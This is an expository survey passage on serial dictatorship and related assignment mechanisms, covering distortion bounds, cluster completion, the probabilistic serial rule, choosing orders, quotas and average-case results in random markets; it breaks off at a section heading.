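The proof that a random order loses at most a factor of $n$ bounds the cost turn by turn. If the designer stops with $k$ agents unmatched, the bounds for the turns taken so far add up to

$$\frac{n-k}{k+1}\,\mathrm{OPT},$$

as Anari and colleagues showed in 2023. With 1,000 agents, the bound is 1,000 times the optimum for a complete run, about 500 if the last agent is left out, 90 if the last ten are, and less than 9 if the last 100 are. OPT is still the best total for all 1,000 agents. A designer who can leave a fixed share of the agents without an item therefore gets a factor that does not grow with the market.

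Usually every agent needs an item, and one way to finish is to compute a second, complete assignment by some other rule and lay it over the partial one. Each leftover agent goes to her item in the second assignment. If another agent already holds it, she moves on to that agent's item in the second assignment, and so on until she reaches a free item, which she takes. If the partial assignment costs $c$ and the complete one costs $C$, the result costs at most $2c+C$. The early choosers keep their items, but the bound includes all of $C$ however few agents are left, so it is no better than the second rule's guarantee.

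### Cluster completion

Charikar and colleagues found a repair whose cost is proportional to the number of leftover agents. They call it cluster completion.

1. Before anyone chooses, divide the agents and items into clusters. Each cluster has as many agents as items, and its agents should be near its items.
2. Run random serial dictatorship until $k$ agents remain.
3. Give a leftover agent any free item in her cluster.
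4. If there is none, an agent from another cluster must hold one of the items, since the cluster has as many items as agents and one of its agents has nothing. Give that item to the leftover agent. The agent who loses it now needs an item from her own cluster, and the search continues there.
5. Stop when someone reaches a free item, and repeat for the next leftover agent.

The search can always reach a free item. Otherwise, agents of the reachable clusters would hold all the items in those clusters, so each of these agents would have an item.

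The chain also never needs to visit a cluster twice. If it did, the agent it reached there first could take the item intended for the later one, which cuts out the loop. Let $w_j$ be the largest distance between an agent and an item in cluster $j$, and let $W = \sum_j w_j$. One chain adds at most $W$ to the total, and $k$ chains add at most $kW$. Every agent ends up with either the item she chose or one from her own cluster.

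In the earlier example, agents at 1, 2, 4 and 8 choose from left to right among items at 0, 2, 4 and 8. Suppose the designer stops with one agent unmatched. The first three have taken the items at 2, 4 and 8, so only the item at 0 is free. Giving it to the agent at 8 would bring the total distance to 15. The designer could instead repair the matching using clusters. The agents at 1 and 2 share a cluster with the items at 0 and 2, while the agents at 4 and 8 each form a cluster with the item at their own position. The agent at 8 gets the item at 8, which displaces the agent at 4. That agent gets the item at 4, which displaces the agent at 2, who gets the item at 0. The total distance is then 3, and nobody travels farther than 2.

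### Forming clusters from rankings

The designer cannot see the distances, so they must build the clusters from the rankings, using a variant of RepMatch. A cluster of $s$ agents claims its representative's $s$ favourite items. When two clusters claim the same item, RepMatch merges them and keeps one of their representatives. Once no claims overlap, each cluster gets the items it claims.

*Fair metric distortion for matching with preferences* (Hastings and Ramakrishnan, 2025) simplifies RepMatch by always keeping the representative of the larger cluster. Charikar and colleagues instead choose the representative at random, with probabilities that depend on the sizes of the two clusters.

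To see why randomness helps, define a cluster's radius as the largest distance from its representative to any member, or to any item that a member has in the best assignment. At least $s$ items lie within the radius of a cluster of $s$ agents, so the representative's $s$ favourites do too. If two clusters with radii $D$ and $E$ claim the same item, their representatives are at most $D+E$ apart. The merged cluster has a radius of at most $D+2E$ if the representative of the first cluster stays, and at most $2D+E$ if the other one does. A fair coin gives an average of at most

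$$\tfrac32\,(D+E).$$

The radii add up to OPT at the start, when each agent's radius is her distance in the best assignment. Each time the clusters double in size, the sum grows on average by at most half. After $\log_2 n$ doublings it is at most

$$\left(\tfrac32\right)^{\log_2 n}\mathrm{OPT} = n^{\theta}\,\mathrm{OPT}, \qquad \theta=\log_2\tfrac32\approx 0.585.$$

Without the coin flip, the larger radius could count double at every stage. The sum could then double each time, and the exponent would be 1.

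Clusters of different sizes need a biased coin. If the sizes are $p\ge q$, the smaller cluster's representative stays with probability $(1+q/p)^\theta-1$, which is 1/2 for equal sizes and about 0.27 when one cluster is twice as large as the other. Then the sum over clusters of the radius divided by $(\text{size})^\theta$ does not increase in expectation. An agent and an item in the same cluster are at most two radii apart, so the expected value of $W$ is at most $2n^\theta\,\mathrm{OPT}$.

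In the four-agent example, a fair coin decides whether the agent at 1 or the agent at 2 represents the first merged cluster. If the agent at 1 is chosen, the clusters are the ones used above and $W$ is 2. If the agent at 2 is chosen, the agent at 4 joins their cluster, and $W$ rises to 4 or 8 depending on the next draw. $W$ averages about 3.5, and the bound is 4.5.

### The first factor below n

The costs of the early choices and of the repair add up to an expected factor of at most

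$$\frac{n-k}{k+1}+2k\,n^\theta.$$

Apart from constants, the two terms are $n/k$ and $kn^\theta$, so stopping earlier, which raises $k$, lowers the first and raises the second. They are equal when $k=n^{(1-\theta)/2}$, or about $n^{0.21}$, and each is then $n^{(1+\theta)/2}=n^{\log_4 3}$, or about $n^{0.7925}$. A year earlier, Hastings and Ramakrishnan had described achieving a factor that grows more slowly than $n$ as a challenging open problem.

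The number of agents left over is tiny even in large markets. The table gives the value of $k$ that minimises the bound.

| Agents | Left for the repair | Bound on early choices | Bound on repair | Total | Bound for a complete run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 79 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1,999 | 1,750 | 3,749 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 83,332 | 71,155 | 154,487 | 1,000,000 |

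These are guarantees against the worst possible distances, and they say little about typical markets. The improvement at 100 agents is slight.

Charikar and colleagues started from the low cost of the truncated rule and asked GPT-6 Astra how to complete the partial assignment. The model developed cluster completion.

They also present a rule, mostly generated by GPT-6 Astra, that does not use serial dictatorship. It processes all the overlapping claims at once and picks a set of clusters whose claims do not conflict. It then either serves clusters their favourite items or merges the others into the chosen set. Serving works better when the set is large, because it removes many clusters at once, and merging works better when the set is small. The factor is of order $n^{0.951}$, which is worse than $n^{0.7925}$ but shows that a more careful version of RepMatch can also get below $n$.

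### The same pattern under the probabilistic serial rule

When the probabilistic serial rule runs on the four-agent line, the item at 2 runs out at time 1/2, the item at 4 at time 3/4 and the item at 8 at time 7/8. Agents move on when the item they are eating runs out, and the agent at 8 spends the last eighth eating the item at 0. Every agent's expected distance is 1, so the total is 4, while the optimum is 1. With $n$ agents placed in the same way, the ratio of total to optimum is $n$.

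Other markets are far worse. Charikar and colleagues replace each intermediate position with two locations, each with one agent and one item. Agents whose own item is gone reach the next pair of locations at different times, so the disturbance dies out more slowly.

- Three agents are now eating the second item, which has $\delta$ left, so it runs out after a further $\delta/3$.
- Meanwhile, two agents are eating the first item of the next pair. It has $\delta/3$ left when a third agent joins them, and it lasts another $\delta/9$.
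- The time remaining is then $\delta - \delta/3 - \delta/9 = \tfrac59\delta$.

Each step therefore multiplies the time that the farthest agent spends on the leftmost item by 5/9, instead of the 1/2 on the simple line. The distance still doubles, so her expected cost grows by a factor of 10/9 per step. Each step uses two agents, so the approximation factor is at least $(10/9)^{n/2-2}$, which is about 157 with 100 agents and more than $10^{22}$ with 1,000. Charikar and colleagues prove that the approximation factor in any market is at most a constant times this bound.

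Almost all of this cost arises at the end. The shares eaten by time $t$ cost at most $\frac{t}{1-t}$ times the optimum, a factor of 1 at time 0.5 and 99 at time 0.99. If the designer stops at time $1-\frac{1}{2n}$, the uneaten shares add up to half an item, so every item is at least half eaten. Doubling the eaten shares is then enough to form a complete assignment, which costs at most $4n-2$ times the optimum. This method does not work with an earlier stop, because when everyone has the same ranking, the last item becomes half eaten only at that moment.

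A tiny change in the stopping time thus reduces an exponential factor to order $n$. Doubling alone cannot do much better, because the branching instances on which random serial dictatorship performs badly also force a factor of order $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ here. Stopping at time $1-k/n$ and using cluster completion, which also works with shares, gives the same factor of $n^{0.7925}$ as before.

### Removing the lottery

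These rules use lotteries, but some institutions may want a rule that always returns the same assignment for the same rankings. Anari and colleagues noticed that a designer can build one from the probability that the lottery makes each pair. The pairs with probability at least $1/n^2$ always include a complete assignment, whose total distance is at most $n^2$ times the lottery's average, but that factor is too large to be useful.

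They proposed looking for a thin matching instead. An assignment is $\beta$-thin if, for every way of splitting the agents and items into two groups, it has at most $\beta$ times as many pairs across the split as the lottery has on average. This bounds distances because any metric is, up to a factor of order $\log n$, a weighted sum of splits, where each split puts two points at distance 1 if it separates them and 0 otherwise. The total distance of a $\beta$-thin assignment is therefore at most order $\beta\log n$ times the lottery's expected total distance.

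In *On Thin Perfect Matchings up to Polylogarithmic Factors*, Haqi and Oveis Gharan find such an assignment using a weighted tree that summarises the lottery. For every split, the tree gives the average number of pairs that cross the split to within a factor of order $\log n\,\log\log n$. They work from the leaves of the tree to the root, pairing agents with items wherever possible and passing only the surplus upwards. If a branch contains seven agents and five items, two agents leave it, which is the fewest possible in any complete assignment. This makes $\beta$ of order $\log n\,\log\log n$. Some of the pairs may be ones that the lottery never makes. Allowing these is necessary because $\beta$ can be of order $n$ if only the lottery's own pairs are used.

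Together with the $\log n$ for the splits, this gives the extra factor of order $\log^2 n\,\log\log n$ mentioned earlier, so the best deterministic factor is now $n^{0.7925}$ times these logarithms. For large $n$ this is far below RepMatch's $n^2$, but with 10,000 agents the logarithms come to about 190 (using natural logarithms and ignoring constants), whereas stopping early improves on $n$ by a factor of only about 7.

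The conversion also requires the pairing probabilities. Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013), in *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship*, prove that calculating them exactly for random serial dictatorship is #P-complete, so no fast method exists unless a widely held conjecture is false. Because the rule is easy to run, a designer can estimate the probabilities from many runs, as Anari and colleagues do for partial assignments. These estimates reintroduce some randomness.

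### What the designer gives up

Random serial dictatorship is no longer truthful with cluster completion, because an agent's report affects the clusters as well as her own choice. A market with three agents shows this. Agents A, B and C are at 1, 2 and 4, and the items are at 0, 2 and 4. B ranks the items in the order 2, 4, 0. Suppose the designer stops with one agent unmatched.

If B is honest, she first merges with A. Half the time A represents them, and the two share the items at 0 and 2. B then gets the item at 0, her last choice, in three of the six orders, including one in which she had chosen the item at 4 and the repair gives that item to C. Otherwise all three agents form one cluster, and B gets the item at 0 in two of the six orders. Her overall chance of getting her last choice is 5/12.

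If B submits C's ranking, 4, 2, 0, the three agents always form a single cluster, and her chance of getting the item at 0 falls to 1/3. The lie makes her less likely to get her favourite, but she benefits if she mainly wants to avoid the item at 0.

The known lower bound for truthful rules does not exclude one that achieves a factor of $n^{0.7925}$. Charikar and colleagues ask whether a rule can achieve a similar factor while remaining at least approximately truthful or envy-free. No one has tested these rules on data, but Charikar and colleagues suggest trying them on the assignment of papers to reviewers, where a cluster might correspond to a research community and the papers in its field.

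An assignment with a low total distance can also send one agent very far. Hastings and Ramakrishnan show that an assignment's factors for the total distance and the longest distance can differ by a multiple of order $n$, with either one larger. Their version of RepMatch has a factor of order $n^{1.58}$ for the longest distance, compared with $n^2$ for the total. No rule can guarantee a factor below 7 for the longest distance, but a constant factor may be possible.

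For the total distance, the best possible factor is between order $\log n$ and order $n^{0.7925}$. The uncertainty comes from complicated metrics. On a line, the best possible factor is 3, and the algorithm in *Optimal Metric Distortion for Matching on the Line* (Filos-Ratsikas, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2025) achieves it for the total and the longest distance at once.

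## Choosing the order, adding capacity and setting quotas

Cluster completion lowers the worst-case cost of random serial dictatorship but gives agents a reason to lie. A designer can also improve the rule while keeping it a plain sequence of choices, by setting the order in which agents choose, the number of places at each facility and the number of items each agent takes. The rule stays truthful if these settings don't depend on the agents' reports and each agent has a single turn.

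### What a good order is worth

*Welfare-Optimal Serial Dictatorships have Polynomial Query Complexity* (Caragiannis, Mehlhorn and Rathi, 2024) uses a two-agent example to show how much the order can matter. Agent 1 values item a at 9 and item b at 1, while agent 2 values them at 10 and 8. The total value is 17 if agent 1 chooses first and 11 if agent 2 does.

The designer needs the agents' values to find the better order, but asking for them gives the agents a reason to lie, as in the earlier example of an agent who exaggerated hers. If the designer picks the order with the highest total reported value, agent 2 can go first and get *a* by claiming that *b* is worthless to her.

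Caragiannis and Rathi (2022), in *Optimizing over Serial Dictatorships*, study how close a designer can get to the best order by asking few questions. Each question names an agent and a sequence of other agents, and the answer is the value she would get by choosing right after them. The model also covers settings beyond item allocation, and earlier choices may affect later agents in almost any way, as long as no agent is worse off when some of those ahead of her drop out.

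One method for this general model draws $c$ agents at random, tries every order of them and puts the best order at the front, with the other agents following in any order. On average, the $c$ agents contribute $c/n$ of the best total, and moving them to the front in the same relative order cannot lower their values. The factor is therefore at most $n/c$, and the method takes $c \cdot c!$ questions. With 100 agents, $c=5$ guarantees a factor of 20 with 600 questions, and $c=8$ guarantees 12.5 with 322,560.

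If the number of questions is at most polynomial in $n$, the best achievable factor is of order $n \ln\ln n/\ln n$. The bad instances have a hidden order of all the agents. An agent gets 1 if fewer than $c$ agents are ahead of her or if those ahead follow the hidden order, and 0 otherwise. A question gives useful information only if its first $c$ agents follow the hidden order, which has probability $1/c!$.

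### Finding the order in structured problems

The guarantees are far better when agents choose items. At each turn, the designer can ask every waiting agent how much she values the item she would take now, and let the agent with the highest answer go next. Caragiannis and Rathi prove that this method has an approximation factor of 2, using the same argument as for greedy matching. In the two-agent example, it puts agent 2 first and gets 11 out of 17.

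Caragiannis, Mehlhorn and Rathi later found a method that always identifies the best order. It needs at most about $n^5$ questions, or $n^4$ if no agent values two items equally. By comparison, 20 agents can be ordered in more than $10^{18}$ ways.

1. Ask each agent for her value for her favourite item, and use it as an upper limit on her values for all the others.
2. Find the assignment with the highest total under these limits, and an order that would produce it if the limits were the true values.
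3. Question the agents in that order. If everyone picks the expected item at the expected value, the assignment is optimal, because no other can exceed its own limits.
4. Otherwise, an answer has revealed a new value, lowered a limit or corrected a tie. Return to the second step.

In the example, both agents name a, so the upper limits for b are 9 and 10, and either assignment could total as much as 19. Trying the order 1-2 shows that agent 2 values b at 8, which lowers that assignment's total to 17. The order 2-1 could still reach 19, but trying it shows that agent 1 values b at only 1, which lowers its total to 11. The order 1-2 is therefore best.

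In some problems, the designer doesn't need to ask the agents anything. Suppose each agent draws a link to one other agent, and the links may not form a loop. The designer fixes a list of the agents and tosses a coin to decide whether they act in that order or in reverse. An agent who acts before her favourite target can link to that target, because the target has no outgoing link yet and no loop can form. Each agent therefore gets her favourite link with probability at least 1/2, which gives an approximation factor of 2. The rule is truthful because the designer never uses the agents' reports.

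In another problem, each agent sets a yes-or-no switch, and the goal is to satisfy weighted conditions such as "switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off". Each agent in turn picks the setting that satisfies the greater weight of conditions still unsatisfied. Each of these conditions that mentions her switch would be met by one of its two settings, so her choice satisfies at least half of their total weight. Serial dictatorship therefore has an approximation factor of at most 2 for every fixed order.

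How much choosing the order can help depends on how close the best order comes to the optimum. Caragiannis and Rathi define the price of serial dictatorship as the worst-case ratio between the optimal total and the best total that any order achieves. It is 1 for items and links, where some order always reaches the optimum. For switches it lies between 3/2 and 2, so even the best order can lose a third of the optimum.

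### Payments that restore truthfulness

A designer who can charge the agents can let the order depend on their reports. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, each agent pays the amount by which her report lowers the others' total value. In the example, if agent 1 valued everything at zero, the designer would put agent 2 first, and agent 2 would get 10 instead of 8. Agent 1 therefore pays 2, and agent 2 pays nothing. If agent 2 lies about b, she gets a but pays 8, because her report lowers agent 1's value from 9 to 1. That leaves her with 2, while she would have 8 if she reported honestly.

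These payments make both the random-group method and the exact method truthful, but no payments can do this for the method that lets the agent with the highest value go next.

- If agent 1 values them at 1.1 and 1, she goes first and gets the first item, which is worth only 0.1 more to her than the second.
- If she values them at 0.9 and 0, agent 2 goes first and agent 1 gets the second item, although the first is worth 0.9 more to her.

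The extra charge for the first item must be at most 0.1 to deter lies in the first case and at least 0.9 to deter them in the second.

Institutions that use serial dictatorship usually cannot use payments. Without payments, every truthful rule for Caragiannis and Rathi's general model has an approximation factor of at least $n$, and a random order already guarantees a factor of $n$. Their work is therefore of little use to a housing office that cannot charge for rooms, unless the office learns about the students' values from something other than their reports.

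### Ordering agents by existing priorities

School systems often have information that students cannot easily manipulate, such as each school's legal priorities over applicants. A student has justified envy if she prefers another student's school to her own and has higher priority there than that student. Serial dictatorship ignores priorities, so it can produce many such cases. In *Making Serial Dictatorships Fair*, Hamdan (2026) looks for the order that minimises the expected number of these cases.

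The order depends on the priorities and on an assumed distribution of preferences, but not on what the students report, so the rule remains truthful. An order based on reports could avoid more violations. For example, the designer could let a student go first if her favourite school also ranks her highest, since nobody could then have justified envy of her. But students would then have a reason to name a school that ranks them highest as their favourite in order to move up.

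Hamdan's first theorem assumes that each school has one seat and that all students rank the schools the same way, with every common ranking equally likely. Every later student then envies every earlier one, and all that matters is whether the earlier student's school ranks the later student higher. The best order is the Kemeny ranking from voting theory, which has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the schools' priority lists, summed over all schools.

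Hamdan gives an example with five students and five schools, whose priority lists are:

| School | Priority order of students |
|---|---|
| a | 1, 4, 3, 2, 5 |
| b | 5, 1, 3, 4, 2 |
| c | 2, 3, 4, 1, 5 |
| d | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| e | 4, 2, 1, 5, 3 |

The Kemeny ranking is 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. It disagrees with the lists 18 times. Under the theorem's assumptions, each disagreement leads to justified envy with probability 1/5, so the expected number of cases of envy is 3.6. A random order would produce 5 on average, because each of the ten pairs of students is equally likely to be in either order.

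The theorem extends to other preferences and capacities if some disagreements get more weight than others. If students' preferences are independent, a student is more likely to envy someone far ahead of her than someone just ahead, so disagreements about distant positions get more weight. If every school has at least two seats, the second student to choose never envies the first, so a disagreement between those two positions gets no weight. A designer needs a reasonable forecast of preferences to set these weights. A bad forecast leads to more priority violations but does not give anyone a reason to lie.

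### Adding places

When cost is distance, a designer can protect a fixed order from its exponential worst case by adding places. Caragiannis and colleagues multiply the capacity of every school, clinic or car park by a whole number $g$. The result is still serial dictatorship, so it is still truthful. They compare its total distance with that of the best assignment under the original capacities, and find the exact worst-case factor for every $g$:

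$$
\begin{array}{ll}
g = 1: & 2^n - 1 \\
g = 2: & \log_2(n+1) \\
g \ge 3: & \dfrac{g}{g-2}
\end{array}
$$

The factor is 3 for tripled capacity, 2 for quadrupled capacity and 1.25 for ten times the capacity, however many agents there are.

The bad instances are again on a line. Groups of agents are at 1, 2, 4 and 8, and each group is $g$ times as large as the next. Originally, 2, 4 and 8 each have as many places as agents, 0 has as many places as there are agents at 1, and 16 has one place. The places at 0 are shifted slightly left to break ties. In the best assignment, the agents at 1 go to 0 and everyone else gets a place at their own location.

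If we multiply every capacity by $g$ and the agents choose from left to right, the agents at 1 exactly fill the enlarged facility at 2, so the agents at 2 must go to the one at 4, which they fill, and so on.

| | $g=2$ | $g=3$ | $g=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at 1, 2, 4, 8 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 27, 9, 3, 1 | 64, 16, 4, 1 |
| Distance travelled by each group | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 27, 18, 12, 8 | 64, 32, 16, 8 |
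| Total distance | 32 | 65 | 120 |
| Optimum with original capacities | 8 | 27 | 64 |
| Ratio | 4 | 2.41 | 1.88 |

Each step to the right doubles the distance but divides the number of displaced agents by $g$, so the ratio is $1 + 2/g + (2/g)^2 + \dots$ As the number of groups grows, the ratio approaches 3 for $g=3$ and 2 for $g=4$. For $g=2$, every group adds the same amount, so the ratio grows logarithmically with the number of agents. Caragiannis and colleagues use linear programming to prove that no instance is worse.

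The choice of benchmark matters. Suppose there are three agents at each of the points 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a line, and three places at each of 0, 2, 4 and 8. If the agents choose from left to right, the total distance is 45 and the optimum is 3, a ratio of 15. These capacities are three times those of a market with single places, but the guarantee for $g=3$ does not apply, because it requires the original capacities to be enough for everyone and the four original places could not hold twelve agents. Where it does apply, at least two thirds of the places stay empty after tripling, which is expensive for schools but perhaps reasonable for parking. Adding a fixed number of places to each facility doesn't help much.

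The bounds hold for every order, including a random one. Their paper leaves open how much better a random order does when $g$ is at least 2. In the worst case, doubling the capacity helps more than drawing a random order. With 1,023 agents, a fixed order with doubled capacity has a factor of 10, while the factor for a random order without extra places grows almost in proportion to $n$.

### Several items per agent

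When agents receive several items each, a picking sequence lists whose turn it is at every step. Under the sequence 1-2-2-1, for example, agent 1 picks first and last. In the earlier example, agents 1 and 2 alternate, with rankings a, b, c, d and b, c, d, a. Suppose that agent 1 values a, b, c and d at 4, 3, 2 and 1, and that agent 2 always picks honestly.

| Sequence | Agent 1 if honest | Agent 1's best strategy |
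|---|---|---|
| 1-2-1-2 | a and c, worth 6 | a and b, worth 7 |
| 1-2-2-1 | a and d, worth 5 | a and b, worth 7 |
| 1-1-2-2 | a and b, worth 7 | a and b, worth 7 |
| 1-2-2-2 | a, worth 4 | a, worth 4 |

Under 1-2-2-1, agent 1 gains by taking b first. Agent 2 does not want a, so she takes c and d, and agent 1 can still collect a in her last turn. In the last two sequences, each agent has one uninterrupted turn, so nothing she takes can affect which items are available to her later. These are quota rules, the only truthful rules under the conditions described earlier.

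Repeated turns can be truthful if the designer divides the items into groups in advance and each agent picks exactly once from each group. *Booster Draft Mechanism for Multi-Object Assignment* (Caspari, 2020) borrows this idea from a trading card game. An agent's pick in one group has no effect on any other group, so her best strategy is to take her favourite each time. This assumes that her preference between two items does not depend on what else she has.

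Dividing the items into groups can be wasteful. If agent 1 likes a and b best, agent 2 likes c and d best, and the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}, each agent gets one item from each group, and both would gain by swapping. The method works better when the groups already exist. Caspari's example is a department where each graduate student must teach one course in autumn and one in spring. Students pick their autumn courses in a random order and their spring courses in the reverse order. In a simulation using one economics department's 2018 rankings, this was fairer and more efficient than the department's actual assignment, and it was fairer than serial dictatorship and about as efficient.

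### Setting fair quotas

Quotas let the designer compensate agents who choose late by giving them more items. *Constrained Serial Dictatorships Can Be Fair*, by Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), shows how to calculate the quotas before the agents report their rankings. The designer assumes that an item's value to an agent depends only on where she ranks it, that this value is the same for every agent, and that the rankings come from a known probability distribution. One possible goal is to maximize the lowest expected value among the agents.

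In their example, two agents share five items. Each agent values her first to fifth choices at 50, 10, 4, 2 and 1, and the agents' rankings are independent, with all rankings equally likely. Agent 1 takes her favourites, and agent 2 gets the rest, which are effectively random to her and worth 13.4 each on average.

| Quotas | Agent 1 expects | Agent 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 50 | 53.6 |
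| 2 and 3 | 60 | 40.2 |
| 3 and 2 | 64 | 26.8 |

Quotas of 1 and 4 are best for the worse-off agent. If the values instead fall evenly from 5 to 1, quotas of 2 and 3 give each agent exactly 9. Correlation between the rankings also matters. If both agents have the same ranking, with the original values, quotas of 1 and 4 are still best, but agent 2 gets only 17 while agent 1 gets 50. A designer who misjudges the values or the correlation will choose less fair quotas, but the rule will still be truthful.

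Trying all possible quotas is impractical in large problems, but a simple procedure finds the best ones for the worst-off agent. It starts with quotas of zero, repeatedly adds one item to the quota of whoever has the lowest expected value, and keeps the best quotas found. In the example, the quotas go from 1 and 1 to 1 and 2 and then to 1 and 3, where agent 1 is the worse off with 50. Giving her a second item would reduce agent 2 to 40.2, so the procedure goes back to 1 and 3 and gives the last item to agent 2.

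Bouveret and colleagues use dynamic programming to choose quotas that maximize the sum or the product of the agents' expected values. This works if an agent's expected value depends only on how many items she picks and how many have already been taken, as it does when rankings are identical or when they are independent and uniformly random. Quotas cannot compensate anyone for picking late when there are as many items as agents and each agent must get one.

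### Guarantees without assumptions about preferences

An agent's maximin share is the most value she could guarantee herself by dividing the items into $n$ bundles and receiving the one she values least. This benchmark does not depend on a probability distribution. In *On Truthful Mechanisms for Maximin Share Allocations*, Amanatidis, Birmpas and Markakis (2016) study how much of this share a truthful rule can guarantee when an agent's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for its items.

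Their rule for $m$ items and $n$ agents gives the first $n-1$ agents one item each and the last agent everything else. It uses only rankings, and every agent's maximin share is at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\max\{2,\; m-n+2\}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

times what she gets. For two agents, this factor is 1 with up to three items, 2 with four or five items, and 5 with ten.

The last agent always gets her full maximin share. The others take only $n-1$ items, so however she divides the items into $n$ bundles, at least one remains intact. The agent just before her is the hardest to satisfy, since she may get only her $(n-1)$-th favourite item. The $n-2$ items she likes better can be in at most $n-2$ bundles, so at least two bundles contain only items worth no more to her than the one she gets. Together these two bundles contain at most $m-n+2$ items, so the smaller has at most half of them, and her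 maximin share is at most the value of that bundle.

Equal quotas can be much worse by this standard. If two agents each take two of four items and both value only a and b, the first agent takes both and the second gets nothing, although the second agent's maximin share is one valuable item. Quotas of 1 and 3 avoid this. The worst case for those quotas is a first agent who values all four items equally, because she gets one item and her maximin share is two.

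For two agents and at least four items, no deterministic truthful rule has a factor below 2, even if the agents report numerical values. Cut-and-choose achieves a factor of 1. One agent divides the items into two bundles as equally as she can, and the other takes the bundle she prefers. But this is not truthful, because a divider who knows the other agent's tastes can split the items so that the bundle she is left with is worth more than her share.

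## Average results in random and large markets

Worst-case guarantees hold for every set of preferences, so a few extreme markets determine them. An average-case analysis draws the preferences from a probability distribution and calculates the expected result. It describes typical markets if real preferences roughly follow that distribution.

### The mean rank

Suppose that $n$ agents rank $n$ items, and that each agent's ranking is random and independent of the others. Call the position of an agent's item in her own ranking its rank, so that rank 1 is her favourite. When $k$ items remain, they sit at random places in the ranking of the agent whose turn it is, because the earlier choices did not depend on her tastes. The $n-k$ missing items fall into $k+1$ gaps of equal expected length: one before the first remaining item, one after the last, and the rest in between. The expected rank of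 the best remaining item is therefore

$$1+\frac{n-k}{k+1}=\frac{n+1}{k+1}.$$

Averaging over all the turns gives the mean rank

$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{n+1}{k+1}=\frac{(n+1)(H_{n+1}-1)}{n},$$

where $H_{n+1}=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n+1}$. For 100 agents the mean is about 4.24. The first agent gets her favourite, the 51st expects rank 2, the 91st expects rank 9.2 and the last expects rank 50.5. The last ten agents account for nearly half of the total. A random order gives everyone the same expected rank of 4.24 before the draw, but it does not change the mean.

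The mean rank grows like the logarithm of $n$ because the last few agents have almost no choice. Spare items therefore help a lot. With 110 items for 100 agents, the last agent's expected rank is 9.25 and the mean falls to 2.52. If there are always 10% more items than agents, the mean stays below 2.64 however large the market is.

### The assignment with the lowest mean rank

A designer who knows all the rankings can do much better. In *Rank-optimal assignments in uniform markets*, Nikzad (2022) proves that the lowest possible mean rank stays below about 7.75 as the market grows large, but simulations suggest it is close to 1.83.

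| Agents | Serial dictatorship | Lowest mean rank (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.22 | below 1.83 |
| 100 | 4.24 | below 1.83 |
| 1,000 | 6.49 | 1.83 |
| 10,000 | 8.79 | 1.83 |

About 5% of the items are in nobody's top three, so the proof has to allow for some agents getting something lower on their lists. Nikzad links each agent to her three favourite items, and each item to the three or so agents who rank it highest among those who don't have it in their top three. With at least 50 agents, these links contain a complete assignment with probability at least $1-1/n^3$. An item's three extra agents rank it fairly high, because on average about one agent ranks it fourth, one fifth, and so on. The designer can thus give an unpopular item to someone who doesn't much mind getting it, whereas under serial dictatorship it goes to whoever chooses last.

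Nikzad also shows that no truthful rule always produces the assignment with the lowest mean rank. For example, suppose agent 1 ranks the items a, c, b, agent 2 ranks them a, b, c, and agent 3 ranks them b, c, a. The best assignment gives c to agent 1, a to agent 2 and b to agent 3. If agent 1 instead reports a, b, c, four assignments tie, and a random tie-break gives her a with probability 1/2 and b or c with probability 1/4 each. She prefers this to getting c for certain if she values a highly enough.

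Such a lie requires some knowledge of the other rankings. Troyan (2022), in *(Non-)Obvious Manipulability of Rank-Minimizing Mechanisms*, shows that the rule is not obviously manipulable, meaning that no lie has a better best case or a better worst case than honesty. Nikzad finds that with random rankings, a designer can reach the lowest mean rank with a Bayesian incentive compatible rule. Under such a rule, honesty is best on average over the other agents' possible rankings if they are honest too, but it need not be best against every set of reports, as truthfulness requires.

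### Does a rank of 4 instead of 2 matter?

The average performance of serial dictatorship depends on how an agent's value falls as she moves down her list. On the linear scale of Bhalgat and colleagues, where values fall evenly down the list, serial dictatorship with 100 agents achieves an average value of about 0.968, compared with 0.992 for the assignment with the lowest mean rank. The ratio is about 1.02, far below the worst-case factor of 1.9 that they prove when agents choose in random order.

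In *Average-case Analysis of the Assignment Problem with Independent Preferences*, Gao and Zhang (2019) set each agent's best value to 1 and her worst to 0, and draw the others independently from a single distribution with mean $\mu$. They prove that in large markets, the average ratio of the optimal total value to the total value under random serial dictatorship is at most $1/\mu$. For values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, this bound is 2, compared with the best earlier bound of 3.718.

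The proof compares the random order with random matching, which achieves a total of about $\mu n$, while the optimum is at most $n$. This leaves out what the agents gain by choosing. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, an agent who chooses from $k$ items expects a value of $k/(k+1)$. With 100 agents, the average expected value is 0.958, so the optimum is at most 1.044 times the expected total.

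In such markets, the order hardly affects the total. Suppose there are 1,000 agents with uniform values. The chance that some agent among the first 900 finds nothing worth at least 0.9 is at most

$$900 \times 0.9^{100} \approx 0.024,$$

because each of them has at least 100 items to choose from. Che and Tercieux (2018), in *Payoff equivalence of efficient mechanisms in large matching markets*, use this argument for a fixed order and extend the result to every Pareto optimal rule. In their model, an agent's value for an item depends on a component that everyone shares and on a random component of her own. As the market grows, nearly every agent gets close to the maximum of her own component.

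The general proof is harder because other rules correspond to an order that depends on the preferences. Che and Tercieux consider the dissatisfied agents who choose before, say, the last 10%, and the items that the last 10% take. No dissatisfied agent can have a high random component for any of those items, because they were all still available when she chose. In a large random market, there are almost never a large group of agents and a large group of items with no high random components between them, so the dissatisfied agents must be few. A designer can therefore let a disadvantaged group choose first with almost no reduction in the total. In their simulations with 1,000 agents, the Pareto optimal rules came within 1% of one another.

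The result holds even if the largest possible individual component grows with the market, as long as it grows more slowly than $n/\log n$. It does not apply to mean rank, since a rank can be as large as $n$. Nikzad notes that the possibility of such large ranks is one reason why the random order can do much worse than the best assignment by that measure.

### When only a few agents care

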